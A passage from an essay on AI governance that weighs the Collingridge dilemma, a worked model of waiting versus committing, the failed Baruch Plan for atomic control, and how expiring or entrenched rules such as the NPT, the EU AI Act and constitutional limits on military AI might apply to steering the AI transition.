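Critics of steering point out how little anyone knows about its consequences. In the early 2000s, for example, the Netherlands subsidised power companies that burned palm oil as a green fuel. Researchers then found that draining Asian peatland for plantations could release far more carbon dioxide than the fuel saved. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a general reason for such mistakes in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge is scattered among many people, such as what a shopkeeper knows about her customers, and no planner can collect it all. AI could gather more of this knowledge, but it would also make society more complicated. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas concede that foresight might never catch up with that complexity.

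Uncertainty about how AI will develop is a stronger reason to avoid detailed plans than to avoid simple precautions. A government doesn't need to know what AI will do in 2040 to require a test before a company releases a model.

Powerful people could also steer the transition to their own advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Freedom Bunker reports that Le Pogam also expects expensive rules to keep newcomers out. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, which spares small firms but could still hinder one about to catch up.

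The leading companies could gain financially from a slower race. According to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27 per cent went on serving models that earned revenue. Most of the remaining $6.5 billion or so paid for training, research and free users, and a company could cut its training costs with less risk of falling behind if its rivals did the same. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts for similar reasons that safety is the main motive for slowing down. A policy can benefit both a company and the public, but outsiders then need better evidence than the company's word. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei's outside evaluators would be free to publish most of their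 findings, which could provide some of that evidence.

Letting people experiment also has advantages of its own. Suppose ten countries each try a different way of governing AI, and each way independently has a 20 per cent chance of working well. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89 per cent, and the other countries can copy it. A single world authority would need an 89 per cent chance of choosing a way that works to do as well. But this assumes that a failure harms only the country that tried it. If each experiment also carries a 1 per cent risk of a global disaster, all ten together carry a risk of nearly 10 per cent. Trial and error is therefore better suited to learning how schools should use chatbots than to learning whether an AI can safely design its successor without supervision. Amodei's plan allows for some experiments, since American states could set stricter rules than the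 federal government.

Without deliberate steering, companies would still decide what to build and armies would still decide what to buy. Their early choices could limit everyone else's options, as the US Navy's choice of reactor did. One company or army might eventually become strong enough to steer the transition alone. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas point out that preventing this would take some deliberate steering, so opponents of steering have to explain who would do it.

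## When should a society commit itself, and when should it keep its options open?

People who want to steer the transition also have to decide when to act. *The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) explains why there may be no good moment. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. One of the book's examples is the car. In 1908 governments could still have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

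One response is to act early anyway. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach, quoted and criticised in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018), argues that it is better to manage a technology before society depends on it. That makes control easier, but governments would have to choose rules before they knew which ones they needed.

### How path dependence and speed sharpen the dilemma

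Path dependence strengthens the case against waiting because, as in Arthur's model, a technology becomes harder to displace as its lead grows. It can also prevent people from learning about the alternatives. If every hospital buys the same kind of diagnostic AI, doctors will discover its faults, but nobody will find out whether another kind would have had fewer.

Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge also blamed competition. Companies and countries may all try to perfect the design that everyone expects to win, and stop exploring alternatives.

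A fast transition leaves less time between learning about a problem and losing the chance to fix it. Suppose the harms of a new AI system take five years to become clear, and a society can replace the system cheaply until half its firms depend on it. If reaching that point takes 20 years, the society has 15 years to act on what it knows. If it takes six years, the society has one, and if it takes three, the harms become clear two years too late. AI may speed up some kinds of learning, but nobody can find out how five-year-olds taught mainly by AI will fare as adults until they grow up.

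The dilemma doesn't make control impossible. Parson, Lempert and colleagues (2019), in *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?*, describe it as a persistent tension. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that new technologies often cause familiar harms. For example, regulators can predict how much electricity a data centre will use without understanding the models it runs. The article also notes that countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and that waiting like this works only if the damage doesn't become sudden or irreversible in the meantime. Risks are harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology or when its abilities are broad and poorly defined, and both are true of AI.

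### A worked decision

Suppose a group of countries must choose between two designs for a body to govern advanced AI, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The right design is worth 100 and the wrong one 0, so committing now is worth 50 on average.

If the countries wait, research will show which design is right. But with probability p, others will settle the matter first, for instance because one company's system spreads so widely that nobody can replace it. That outcome is worth 20. The value of waiting is 100 × (1 − p) + 20 × p, or 100 − 80p, which is more than 50 if p is below 0.625. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when others will probably act first, because knowing the right design is worth so much.

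A temporary agreement with those others could change the answer. If it lowered p from 0.7 to 0.4, the value of waiting would rise from 44 to 68, which is more than the value of committing (50), so the countries should wait. But if it lowered p from 0.9 to 0.7, the value of waiting would rise only from 28 to 44, so the countries should still commit and would gain nothing from the agreement. By this reasoning, the value of the pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 depends on whether the pauses restrain everyone who could settle the matter alone.

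The other groups may be making the same calculation. If two groups each expect the other to act first, both may hurry, confirming each other's fears. An agreement could help simply by giving each group a reason to expect the other to wait.

The basic calculation leaves out several things that can change the result.

| Change to the example | Value of committing now | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if p is below |
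|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 − 80p | 0.625 |
| Delay costs 10 | 50 | 90 − 80p | 0.5 |
| Research picks the right design only 60% of the time | 50 | 60 − 40p | 0.25 |
| A third design is worth 60 whatever happens | 60 | 100 − 80p | 0.5 |
| The countries can replace a wrong design later at a cost of 30 | 85 | 100 − 80p | 0.19 |
| The default is a disaster worth −400 | 50 | 100 − 500p | 0.1 |
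| The wrong design is a disaster worth −400 | −150 | 100 − 80p | any value |

Delay does harm if, for example, people die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. False confidence in research is harder to notice than this harm. If p is 0.4, countries that trust their research completely will value waiting at 68. But if the research is right only 60 per cent of the time, waiting is actually worth 44, and they should have committed.

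Collingridge described one way such confidence arises. Electricity planners forecast rising demand and built large power stations to meet it. Customers then used the extra electricity, which made the forecast look correct. If the planners had invested in saving energy instead, they might have found that they needed fewer power stations.

He mainly advised choosing technologies that people can correct, since he doubted that anyone could predict their effects well. As the table shows, early commitment is much safer when the wrong design can be replaced cheaply. According to Genus and Stirling, he favoured small units, short construction times and low fixed costs, and he criticised nuclear power, tower blocks and the space shuttle for lacking them. A health service that followed this advice might buy AI from several suppliers on short contracts. It would probably pay more, because it would give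 up some of the savings of a single large system.

Parson and colleagues are interested in decisions that turn out acceptably in many possible futures, even if they are not the best in any of them. Choosing the design worth 60 is an example. It beats committing to either of the original designs, though waiting is better if p is below 0.5.

The last two rows show why people who agree that the stakes are enormous can disagree about whether to wait. Someone who fears that others will cause a disaster should rarely wait, but someone who fears that the countries' own choice could be disastrous should always wait. In practice both fears may be justified, and nobody knows p.

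### The attempt to control atomic energy

After the Second World War, governments faced a decision of this kind about atomic weapons. In September 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the American science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had already warned that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the proposals that followed.

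The most detailed plan was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so none would have a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end of the transition.

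Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators that no country could veto, and an early survey of Soviet uranium. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss how to enforce the ban.

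Each side was asking the other to take the greater risk first. If the Soviet Union had revealed the location of its mines and factories, it could not have taken back the information, which would have helped its rivals plan an attack. The United States could have rebuilt its bombs, but it would have been without them if the Soviet Union had cheated.

The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls what followed "a debate in name only". On 31 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could go no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

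In terms of the worked example, many American leaders underestimated p. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet with American industry was like comparing an oxcart with a car. But Collingridge's other problem was also present, because the early plans relied on mistakes. The Acheson–Lilienthal report assumed that uranium could be "denatured" to make it useless for bombs, which is technically impossible. It also assumed that uranium was scarce. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that by the 1950s prospectors had found much more of it, and controlling every mine was no longer realistic. Even a successful agreement would have needed major changes within ten years.

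### Was there a real opportunity?

Historians disagree about whether the United States and the Soviet Union missed a chance to avoid the arms race. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) an opportunity to avoid it. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the report but immediately rejected Baruch's revised version. If so, Baruch's changes may have mattered a great deal. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls his plan "an early, serious attempt" at control, whereas the historian Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed it as propaganda.

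Zaidi and Dafoe think the negotiations would almost certainly have failed anyway. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seemed a threat to the Soviet state, and Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. They consider success plausible only if history had been very different. The historian Vladislav Zubok, whom they cite, speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

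Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports, from papers in Stalin's archive, that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But in August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build the bomb, and the article also says he may not have wanted an agreement. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

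People therefore disagree about when the opportunity ended. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, says it ended with the 1949 Soviet test. The Department of Energy's history says the plan was dead by early 1947. If Stalin's decision of August 1945 was final, the opportunity had ended before either plan existed. The archival evidence makes an early date more likely, though historians still know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

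Believing that the time to act is running out can also be dangerous. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, several generals and writers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built its own. According to someone who heard him speak, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that a far worse war was otherwise inevitable. An attack would have killed an enormous number of people to prevent a war that has not happened, although the nuclear powers have come close to one since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

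Atomic energy is also an imperfect guide to AI. Governments controlled the early atomic programmes, while private companies lead in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear tests are easier to detect than progress in AI. But in both cases people have to decide in what order to give up their advantages.

### Commitments that expire or can change

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was due to last 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. This made it easier for hesitant countries to join, because they weren't giving up nuclear weapons forever. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. Some countries without nuclear weapons have since complained that the extension took away their best means of pressing the nuclear powers to disarm.

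An agreement can also expire at a bad time. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and ran out in February 2026, when relations between the two countries were poor. Similarly, companies might agree to delay a dangerous kind of AI for six months because the delay was short, then spend those months preparing to race when it ended. Negotiating an extension well before the deadline would give them less reason to prepare.

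Whether a law continues or lapses by default can matter as much as how many people support it. Suppose each of two chambers of parliament independently has a 70 per cent chance of supporting an AI law when it comes up for review. If the law lapses unless both chambers renew it, it has a 49 per cent chance of surviving. If it continues unless both vote to repeal it, the chance is 91 per cent.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of its rules easier to change than others. It bans some practices, such as using AI to give people social scores that lead to unjustified treatment, and places strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire. As adopted, the Act requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether either list needs to change. Changing the bans requires a new law, but the Commission can change the high-risk list itself unless the European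 Parliament or member governments object. This power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless either of them opposes the renewal.

This makes sense if legislators are surer about the bans than about which uses will prove risky. But a yearly review may be too slow for AI, and the Commission can conclude that nothing needs to change. A review could instead begin after a specific event, such as a model first passing a test of its ability to run a cyberattack without help. Someone would have to design that test before knowing which abilities would matter most.

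### Commitments to make early and make hard to reverse

Some protections may need to be early and durable. Suppose a country is considering a rule that no single person may change the instructions of its military AI. People already know a lot about what happens when one person controls an army, so waiting would teach them little. In the worked example, if they were 95 per cent sure a design was right, committing would be worth 95, and waiting would be better only if p were below about 6 per cent.

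Timing also matters because a president who dislikes the rule will find it easier to block once machines have replaced soldiers who could refuse orders. Rival parties may find it easier to agree on the rule before they know which of them will be in power when the machines arrive.

Collingridge wanted societies to avoid decisions they couldn't take in small steps, so he might have distrusted any permanent rule. Its supporters could reply that this one protects people's ability to correct other mistakes. That is a good reason to entrench it, but only if it is well written. For example, an order that AI soldiers never act against parliament would have been ambiguous in Venezuela in 2017, when two rival assemblies claimed authority.

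A rule that nobody may amend can also fail. The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to one term and prohibited any change to that limit. In 2015 the Supreme Court set the limit aside, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in a disputed election two years later.

A slow amendment process would let people correct mistakes in the rule without making the rule easy to abolish. Sweden's parliament, for instance, has to approve a constitutional change twice, with a general election in between. A country could avoid dangerous delays when AI is changing quickly by letting parliament strengthen the protection with one vote but requiring two votes to weaken it. But a government might then describe a ban on its opponents as a stronger defence against coups, and judges would have to decide whether that was true. As in Honduras, the protection would depend partly on who had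 appointed the judges.
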